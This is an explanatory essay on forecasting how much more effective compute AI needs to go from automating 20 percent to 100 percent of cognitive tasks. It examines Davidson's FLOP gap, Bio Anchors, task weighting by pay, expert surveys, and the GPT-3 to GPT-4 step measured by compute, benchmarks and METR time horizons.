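# From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to Full Automation: How Much Better AI Must Become to Do All Human Work, and How to Measure Its Coverage of Tasks

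## The question and where it comes from

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence want to know how much it must improve to go from doing part of human work to doing all of it. One way to gauge this is to compare it with the improvement from GPT-3, a program that writes text, to GPT-4, the next generation. The American company OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the difference was obvious to people who used both. The question is whether a similar improvement could take AI from doing a fifth of human work to doing all of it.

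The comparison comes from the American writer Scott Alexander, who suggested in 2023 that the answer was no. He was explaining a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). "A fifth" here means roughly a fifth, by pay, of the work people do with their brains. Both men measure an improvement by how much more computation it takes to train the better model, so that measure needs explaining first.

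### What goes into a training run

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models, which continue a given text one word or piece of a word at a time. GPT-3 could already write fluent paragraphs, and Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, likened it to a person who puts no more than a second of thought into each word. GPT-4 works on the same principle but produces better results.

These OpenAI models learned English from text, not from rules written by people. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that start out random. During training, the network guesses the next word in a real piece of text, and a program compares the guess with the actual word and shifts the parameters slightly so that the guess would be a little better next time. A training run is this whole process, repeated over hundreds of billions of words.

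Every guess and every shift requires arithmetic. One arithmetic operation by a computer is one FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the training run. (FLOP/s is a speed, measured in operations per second.) The research group Epoch AI points out that computation is convenient for forecasting because it has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Computation also seems to matter a great deal. Several designs behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had enough computing power to make them competitive.

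Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), estimates that training GPT-3 took about 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* lists the A100, a chip that data centres then rented out for about a dollar an hour, at roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, a single A100 would have needed some 32 years to train GPT-3.

Numbers this long are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so two are a factor of 100 and four are a factor of 10,000. A doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, which keeps the sums simple but can make large differences look small. For example, a gap of four OOMs is a factor 100 times as large as a gap of two. To illustrate the effect of two OOMs more computation, Davidson uses the rule that training data should grow in proportion to model size.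 Under that rule, 100 times the computation trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data.

### Counting better algorithms as more compute

A raw count of FLOP misses the fact that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less arithmetic. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured this for image recognition. They trained leading programs from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The 2019 program needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had.

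Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, folds both kinds of progress into a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose a company trains a new model with ten times the compute of its last one, using algorithms that are three times as efficient. Effective compute is then 30 times higher, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude (1 from the compute and roughly 0.5 from the algorithms). By this way of counting, the company would have got the same model by keeping its old algorithms and using 30 times the compute.

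Davidson measures algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020. His unit, the 2020-FLOP, counts the FLOP that a result would have needed with 2020 algorithms. If a later algorithm reaches the same result with half as many FLOP, each FLOP it uses counts as two 2020-FLOP.

Researchers can try to measure this for a model that exists, as Hernandez and Brown did. For AI that nobody has built, the figure comes from a thought experiment. Davidson imagines giving the experts of 2020 a vast amount of compute and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run, and asks how much compute they would have needed to train such AI. He assumes that some amount would have been enough. He then treats all later progress in algorithms as reducing that amount, however different the new methods are from the old.

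Even the measurable part is hard to measure precisely. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent pace of algorithmic progress differed by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where most of the gains had already been made, and hard ones. An effective-compute figure is always partly an estimate, in a way a count of FLOP need not be.

### Bio Anchors, and what Davidson added

Davidson took this way of thinking from an earlier forecast. As Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to work out when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020, usually called Bio Anchors), forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with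 2020 algorithms, and when somebody would be able to afford that much.

The amount was hard to estimate because nobody had trained anything of the kind. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making one. That question can be answered in different ways, so she made six estimates and gave each a probability of being about right. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary, and the probabilities are Cotra's.

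| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network of roughly brain-like power, learning from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network of similar power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
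| Neural network, medium horizon | The same kind of network as for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same again, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the chance that even the evolutionary amount would fall short. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before it becomes clear whether a change to its parameters helped or hurt. Writing a sentence gives that feedback almost at once, while a research project might take months. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and it alone moves the median by five orders of magnitude.

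Her combined median came to about 10³⁵ FLOP. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. The projections gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander judges that date about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but according to Epoch AI's figures, the actual gain was about 200 percent a year, or a tripling. Davidson's forecast had the same weakness. This error is about how fast effective compute grows, and does not by itself show how much any particular kind of AI needs.

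Bio Anchors has a single threshold for transformative AI. Davidson's report adds a lower one, at AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work, because he wanted to model the progress between the two. AI that can do part of human work can also do part of AI research, so it helps build its own successors. It also attracts investment. Both effects make the upper threshold arrive sooner. With both included, the model's median date for full automation was 2043, about ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors date.

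A model like this requires an estimate of the distance between the two thresholds, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. It measures how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive work than AI that can do a fifth of it. His best guess was 4 orders of magnitude. He cared about the size of the gap because, other things equal, a narrower one leaves people less time between AI's first unmistakable effects on the economy and the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive work.

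### From GPT-2 and GPT-3 to Alexander's argument

Neither kind of AI existed when Davidson wrote, so he had to infer the gap from other evidence, including how much better each new language model seemed than the last. He compared GPT-3 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In his published summary, he describes GPT-3's training run as about 300 times bigger. In the full report, he gets this figure by multiplying a roughly 100-fold increase in compute by an assumed threefold gain from better algorithms. The total is about 2.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

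Davidson invited readers who knew both models to judge how much better the second was. His own "extremely rough sense" was that AI able to do 20 percent of language-based tasks would need about two more improvements of that size before it could do all of them. Two improvements of 2.5 orders of magnitude each make 5. He lowered this to about 4, reasoning that developers had since learned to get more out of each FLOP as they scaled up.

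GPT-4 has no part in this. Davidson released his report in January 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. It was Alexander, retelling the forecast later in the year to readers who by then had GPT-4 to play with, who replaced the old pair of models with the new one. He also drew a different kind of conclusion. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, he observed, but maybe not by as much as an AI that did every human job would have to be better than an AI that did 20 percent of them. From this he inferred that the gap was wider than the 2 orders of magnitude between the two models. Set out in steps, the argument is:

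1. Training GPT-4 took about 2 orders of magnitude more compute than training GPT-3.
2. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was smaller than the improvement from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs to AI that can do 100 percent.
3. Larger improvements take more compute.
4. Therefore, going from 20 to 100 percent takes more than 2 orders of magnitude more compute.

Alexander was describing a framework that places every AI, present or future, on one scale of effective compute, where a higher place means a more capable system. This framework implies that larger improvements take more compute, so he left that premise unstated.

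The conclusion is only a lower bound, so a gap of 3 orders of magnitude would satisfy it, as would a gap of 8. Davidson had estimated how many model generations the gap spans, while Alexander asked only whether one generation would cover it. He made the argument in a couple of sentences, as one of several considerations he called hand-wavy. His "maybe" applies to the comparison of the two improvements. Users had seen the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the other was between two systems that in 2023 existed only as definitions.

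## What it means for AI to do 20 or 100 percent of human work

Davidson defines both ends of his gap as percentages of cognitive tasks, so the size of the gap depends on what counts as a task and how tasks are combined into a percentage.

A job is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer reads contracts, writes to clients and argues in court, and each of those breaks into smaller pieces. Writing to a client, for instance, includes finding the file and checking the facts. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses "task" to mean only the smallest pieces, so he never has to score a task that AI can half do.

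Davidson counts a task as cognitive if someone could in principle do it remotely or if the human brain does it. This includes nearly all office work and a good part of manual work. In his example of a plumber, the cognitive tasks are looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to do next, but not turning the wrench. AI could therefore do 100 percent of cognitive tasks and still be unable to fix a leak. Alexander also notes in his Astral Codex Ten post that even a very smart AI cannot do plumbing until someone connects it to a robot body. "Full automation" in this forecast means automation of all cognitive tasks. One system need not do them all, since Davidson also counts a collection of AIs as AGI.

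### Weighting tasks by pay

Some tasks matter much more than others, so a plain count of them would mean little. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = money all people earn while doing it ÷ money all people earn

For each person, the money earned on a task is the time spent on it multiplied by hourly pay. Imagine an economy of 100 workers in three occupations, all of whom spend part of their time on written correspondence. (Davidson would divide correspondence further, but one task keeps the sum short.)

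| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay | Total pay per hour | Share of time on correspondence | Pay for correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 50 | $30 | $1,500 | 10% | $150 |
| Bookkeeper | 40 | $25 | $1,000 | 20% | $200 |
| Lawyer | 10 | $100 | $1,000 | 35% | $350 |
| All | 100 | | $3,500 | | $700 |

The weight of correspondence is 700 ÷ 3,500, or 20 percent, so AI that could only write everyone's letters and emails would already reach Davidson's lower threshold. Correspondence makes up a smaller share of hours worked, 16.5 percent, because lawyers work about a fifth of the correspondence hours but receive half the pay.

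The sum overstates pay for cognitive work because it counts all pay as cognitive. Plumbers do mental and physical work in the same hour, and the formula has no rule for dividing the wage between them. Suppose half of what the plumbers earn for work other than correspondence is for physical effort. Leaving that half out lowers the total to $2,825 and raises correspondence's share to 25 percent, though AI has not improved. Davidson faces the same problem when he converts his threshold into money. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so 20 percent of their work is worth about $10 trillion. He notes that this figure is a bit high because many tasks are partly physical.

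### Four meanings of "AI can do it"

Suppose people around the world write a billion work emails a day, a figure Davidson uses for illustration. Saying that AI can do this task could mean four different things.

In the weakest sense, AI can do a task if it could do it in principle. For example, a model can write good replies to customers once someone gives it the customer's history and the firm's policy. But in most firms that information is in old databases and employees' heads, and getting it out would take three years. Davidson does not count this as AI being able to do the task.

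He counts a task only when AI can *readily perform* it, meaning that the necessary engineering and changes to the way people work would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. Email counts if new software can connect the databases in six months and pay for itself. The definition doesn't cover quantity, so email would still count if the world had only enough chips to run the model for 200 million emails a day.

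To *readily automate* the task, AI needs enough computing capacity to replace everyone who does it, which here means enough to write more than a billion emails a day of similar quality. The capacity needed can grow as automation proceeds. If AI takes over email and the former email writers become programmers, replacing all the programmers takes more capacity than before.

Employees may go on writing emails that AI could write, because customers distrust machines or managers have not yet made the change. There is little evidence so far that AI has replaced people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Fortune's *ChatGPT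 said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed American adults, in which about 3 percent had lost a job to AI. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a poll of employed people misses anyone who lost a job and has not found another. Neither survey measures how much AI could do if firms reorganised around it.

Davidson uses two of the four meanings. The effective FLOP gap concerns what AI can readily perform. His forecasts of how long the transition will take mostly concern what AI can readily automate, because they also depend on the supply of chips.

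These meanings are easy to confuse, and Davidson arguably confuses them himself. He judged in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, because estimates put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion and 1 percent of the world's pay would be about $500 billion. He was inferring what AI can do from the size of its market, which works only if firms are already buying nearly all the worthwhile automation.

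### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose every job consists of ten tasks of equal weight, and AI can do nine of the ten in each. It can then do 90 percent of tasks but no whole job. If that 90 percent instead made up all the tasks in nine of every ten jobs, AI could do those nine jobs from start to finish and nothing in the tenth. The share of whole jobs AI can do, weighted by pay, can therefore be anywhere from zero to the share of tasks it can do.

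Real jobs look more like the scattered case. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning but few are fully automatable. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that ratings of whole occupations can hide differences between their tasks. People may lose work even when no whole job disappears. A bookkeeper left with one task in ten could serve ten times as many clients, so the firm needs fewer bookkeepers unless its number of clients grows tenfold.

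This matters for the argument about GPT-4 because Alexander restates Davidson's threshold as 20 percent of *jobs*. Taken literally, that is a higher threshold. AI that can do a fifth of all jobs can do at least a fifth of all tasks, and almost certainly many more, since the remaining jobs share many of the same tasks. The upper end is the same for both, because AI that can do every task can do every job. So the gap between 20 and 100 percent of jobs is, if anything, smaller than Davidson's gap between 20 and 100 percent of tasks. Alexander also explains "can automate" as being "theoretically smart enough", which is closer to being able to do the task in principle than to readily performing it. He was writing a popular summary and probably intended neither change. But a reader who judges his comparison by picturing AI that can do a fifth of all jobs is considering a smaller gap than the one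 Davidson estimated.

### Why start at 20 percent

Davidson calls his starting point "fairly arbitrary". He wanted a level at which AI clearly matters to the economy but hasn't remade it. Five percent seemed too low to him, because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might reach it. At 50 percent, AI might already have a nearly transformative impact, and much of the transition he wanted to study would be over.

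The reasoning is reasonable, but it gives no basis for choosing 20 percent over 15 or 30. The gap would be wider if it started at 5 percent and narrower if it started at 50, so Davidson's estimate of 4 orders of magnitude applies only to the gap between 20 and 100 percent.

Different AIs can score the same 20 percent. In the three-occupation economy, a system that writes everyone's correspondence would score 20 percent, and so would one that does 70 percent of the bookkeepers' work and none of anyone else's. The two might need very different amounts of training. Davidson's gap presumably starts from whichever 20 percent is easiest to automate.

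### Hard cases

Physical work complicates the scoring more than the plumber example suggests. Deciding second by second how to move a wrench is a cognitive task, but it is hard to see who would profit from AI that makes those decisions while a human moves the wrench. If nobody would, AI cannot readily perform the task until there are good robots, however capable the AI is. On a strict reading, even the cognitive score depends partly on robotics.

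Tasks that did not exist in 2020 have no weight in the score, because nobody earned money from them that year. AI might therefore cover all the work of 2020 while people earn their living from new tasks. Davidson concedes that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help to create more. This may already have begun, since 6 percent of workers in the poll that Fortune describes had moved into roles created by AI. Davidson's broader description of AGI, as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks a human can do, is a harder test than the weighted score because it would cover the new tasks too.

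People also want a human to do some kinds of work. Davidson treats customers' distrust as a delay to the use of AI. That seems right for a bank's helpline, since distrust can fade, but it doesn't describe someone who wants a human priest or goes to a concert to watch a person play. No amount of training compute will make an AI human, so counting this work would put 100 percent out of reach for reasons unrelated to the effective FLOP gap. For this question, it is better to leave such work out of the total.

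Davidson's definition is less clear about cost than it looks. He sets running costs aside because he expects them to be low. By a standard estimate, matching the human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which ten A100 chips would supply for about $10 an hour, less than most professionals earn. But he admits that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the first AI able to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run. If an AI did an hour of bookkeeping as well as a person but used $500 of computing, no firm would profit from reorganising its work around it. Davidson suggests that in such cases it is more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable than when AI can first do the task.

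Legal responsibility is perhaps the most awkward case. Suppose the law requires a licensed engineer to sign the plans for a bridge, so that someone is accountable if it falls. AI could do all the calculations and still not be allowed to sign. Davidson counts regulation as a delay in using AI, which means that AI "can" do this work. However, no firm can change the law within a year by making it a priority, so the wording of "readily perform" suggests that AI can't. It helps to split the job, crediting AI with the calculations and leaving the signature to the engineer. But the formula weights tasks by time, so it would give almost no weight to a signature that takes a minute, even if the client is largely paying for someone to be accountable.

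### What AI researchers answered

Such differences in definition can move a forecast by decades. The clearest demonstration comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything people do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey. In it, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues responded, about 15 percent of those contacted.

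One group of 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". This standard is stricter than Davidson's because it requires machines to beat people on both quality and price, and because it includes physical work. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

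| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates should be close together. Automating 20 or 90 percent of tasks is different from automating the same percentage of jobs, but at 100 percent the two are the same, because jobs are made up of tasks. Yet there was a gap between the dates in all three surveys, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

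The researchers suggest several possible reasons why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Only the task question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who got the occupation question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have estimated when society would adopt the machines, despite being instructed otherwise. Physical work seems unlikely to explain much of the difference by itself, because respondents in the same survey expected AI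 to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040, long before the 2116 estimate for automating all occupations.

Less obvious changes of wording also mattered. Some respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, while the others estimated years for fixed probabilities. For the task question, the first group's answers put a 50 percent probability 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

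The survey is also becoming dated. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field, still cited the 2023 figures in April 2026.

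Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, responded to the split by merging the two questions with equal weight. In his analysis, the median expert gives a 20 percent chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The LessWrong post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* uses this result to correct people who expect AI much sooner. Merging stops people from quoting only the date that suits them, but if the respondents understood the two questions differently, the combined forecast doesn't describe either event.

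Other surveys have asked for percentages, which comes closer to Davidson's scale. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks humans are paid to do could feasibly be automated already. The median answer was 21.5 percent. That is above Davidson's 20 percent starting point, yet five years later he put AI's share below 1 percent. The estimates differ because "feasibly" is a much looser test than Davidson's, which requires a profitable switch to AI within a year and enough chips to replace everyone. The same respondents gave even odds that AI would be capable of automating 90 percent of tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50, so they expected the step from 90 to 99 percent to take as long as reaching 90 percent.

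Sacher, Cotter and colleagues reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that over half of the staff of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers in general. Some of that difference may reflect what Anthropic's staff know about AI, and some may reflect the work they do, since a job at an AI company probably contains far more of the work that AI already does well than the average American job.

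## How large the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was

How much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 depends on the measure. Alexander's figure of 2 orders of magnitude refers to training compute and is about right. Measures of what the models could do are harder to interpret, and one of the best does not go back as far as GPT-3.

### Training compute

OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for outsiders to work out its compute. The model has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the guess and four to work out the correction:

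6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*GPT-4 Predictions* quotes almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³, from Epoch AI's dataset.

The same calculation can't be done for GPT-4, because OpenAI kept the details secret. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. If 25,000 A100 chips, roughly the number rumoured at the time, ran for 90 days at half their top speed, or 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, the total would be 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 60-day run would reduce that by a third, so uncertainty about the run's length alone makes such an estimate imprecise.

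Epoch AI's two figures differ by a factor of about 67, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, so Alexander's figure of 2 is a fair rounding. If the GPT-4 estimate is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the step is between 1.5 and 2.1 orders of magnitude.

However, in the same post he puts GPT-4's training compute at about 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate. If that were right, GPT-4 would have used only three times as much compute as GPT-3, a step of half an order of magnitude. His argument about the two models relies on the ratio rather than this figure, so the error does not affect it.

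### Adding better algorithms

Effective compute also counts the algorithmic progress made between GPT-3 and GPT-4. How much this adds depends on the assumed rate of progress. Cotra assumed gains of about 30 percent a year, and Epoch AI's later figures implied a tripling each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a faster rate, with the compute needed for a given capability falling about sixfold each year. The table applies each rate to the 2.8 years between the two releases.

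| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over 2.8 years | Step in effective compute | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2 times | 140 times | 2.1 |
| 3 times | 22 times | 1,450 times | 3.2 |
| 6 times | 150 times | 10,000 times | 4.0 |

The middle row seems the most sensible. The sixfold rate comes from frontier models up to November 2025, so it includes gains from newer training methods that GPT-4 did not have. It also counts as "software" every improvement that extra training compute does not explain. Davidson measured his gap in effective compute, so about 3 orders of magnitude is a better figure to compare with it than 2.

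### Exams and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. OpenAI published GPT-3's scores on dozens of benchmarks in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and the scores of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Other papers from 2020 and 2021 report GPT-3's results on academic subjects and programming.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
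|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 academic subjects) | 43.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 51.5% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.3% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 77.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 0% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

The same step is worth 10 percentage points on pronouns and 67 on programming. A test can register an improvement only while the model is neither hopeless at it nor close to perfect, and GPT-3 was already decent at pronouns and hopeless at programs. Counting mistakes instead of correct answers doesn't settle the matter. GPT-4 made about a quarter as many mistakes as GPT-3 on MMLU, but more than half as many on WinoGrande. (The models also saw different numbers of worked examples before answering, so small differences mean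 little.)

The result most people remember is from the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10 percent of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10 percent. This comparison covers only the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, since OpenAI did not report a bar exam score for GPT-3.

The percentile was also too high. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced it to figures for the February sitting, which many people take because they failed in July. Compared with people who took a July exam, GPT-4 ranked below the 69th percentile. Martínez put it at about the 62nd among first-time takers and, among those who passed, at the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays. The dispute is mostly about the comparison group, and GPT-4's score of 298 is still a comfortable pass.

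### Time horizons

Test scores have no natural unit, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure expressed in human working time. METR, a non-profit institute in Berkeley, tests what AI models can do, using tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check the results.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where nobody has produced a reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run of the task. The people are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours, and probably less for someone who knows the code. The AI model then tries each task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task,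 which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time for the task, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t = h. For GPT-4, the current version of the measure gives a 50 percent horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 37 seconds. The curve through those two points predicts that GPT-4 would complete about 15 percent of 40-minute tasks.

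The horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so a model can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon and succeed at longer ones. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over 2 hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In the original version of the measure, the horizons were 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 5 minutes for GPT-4. GPT-4's horizon was thus about 33 times GPT-3's, or about five doublings. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, it left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because running them would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

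*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so ratios between models are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves.

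A more awkward problem is that equal ratios between time horizons may not be equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, as does much of the progress just after it.

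### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to rescue benchmark scores by joining many tests into one long scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for its slope, meaning how fast scores climb as capability rises. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is:

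score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50 percent on it. A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce the real scores, which in the original work came from around 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. For example, if an old model and a middling one both took an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new model both took a hard benchmark, the middling model's scores link the other two.

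The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If the formula is right, a gain of 10 points means the same improvement anywhere on the scale. But another formula could rank the models identically and space them differently.

GPT-4 led the index for a record length of time, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130, later took the lead, so GPT-4's score should be lower, probably in the low or middle 120s. GPT-3 is not in the series of index scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had to add an older GPT-3.5 result to extend the series back even to March 2022.

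METR's time horizons still allow a rough guess at the size of the step. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The five doublings between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would then equal about 25 points, which would put GPT-3 near 100. This assumes that the same ratio holds for models much weaker than those used to derive it. Because the guess is converted from METR's result, it can't be used to check that result.

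### What came from scale and what from tuning

GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 both in size and in post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. The original GPT-3 only continued text, so a user who typed a question might get back a list of similar questions. OpenAI later changed this with two stages of post-training. In the first, instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of requests with good responses. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, another network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to produce responses that this network rates highly.

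By one measure, post-training made up for a more than 100-fold difference in model size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Training on human feedback barely changed GPT-4's exam scores. In OpenAI's tests, its average on multiple-choice exams was 73.7 percent before the training and 74.0 percent after. Tuning made the models much better at doing what the user asked, but the knowledge needed for an exam came mostly from predicting text. When worked examples come before each question, they show even an untuned model what to do.

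GPT-3.5, which had the tuning but not GPT-4's scale, covered about 60 percent of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on MMLU, 70 percent of the gain on HumanEval, and two of the five doublings in time horizon. These shares don't measure the contribution of tuning, because OpenAI had also done a new training run for GPT-3.5, to test the computer system it was building for GPT-4, and had trained the model on a lot of program code. The shares do suggest that tuning explains more of the difference users noticed than of the difference in what the models could do. Someone who went straight from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4 got a larger model and a more obliging one at once, and couldn't tell how much each change contributed.

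### How many such steps since

GPT-4 came out more than three and a half years ago. For each measure, the table divides the progress since then by the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using the most advanced model with a usable figure.

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the later model | Steps since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.8 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs (Grok-3, 2025) | 0.7 |
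| Effective compute, efficiency tripling yearly | 3.2 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs (Grok-3's compute with late-2026 algorithms) | 1.0 |
| METR time horizon | 5 doublings | 9 doublings (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | 1.8 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 25 points | 35 to 40 points (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | about 1.5 |

GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, which left only 13.6 points for later models to gain. Older exams like MMLU can therefore no longer measure another step of that size.

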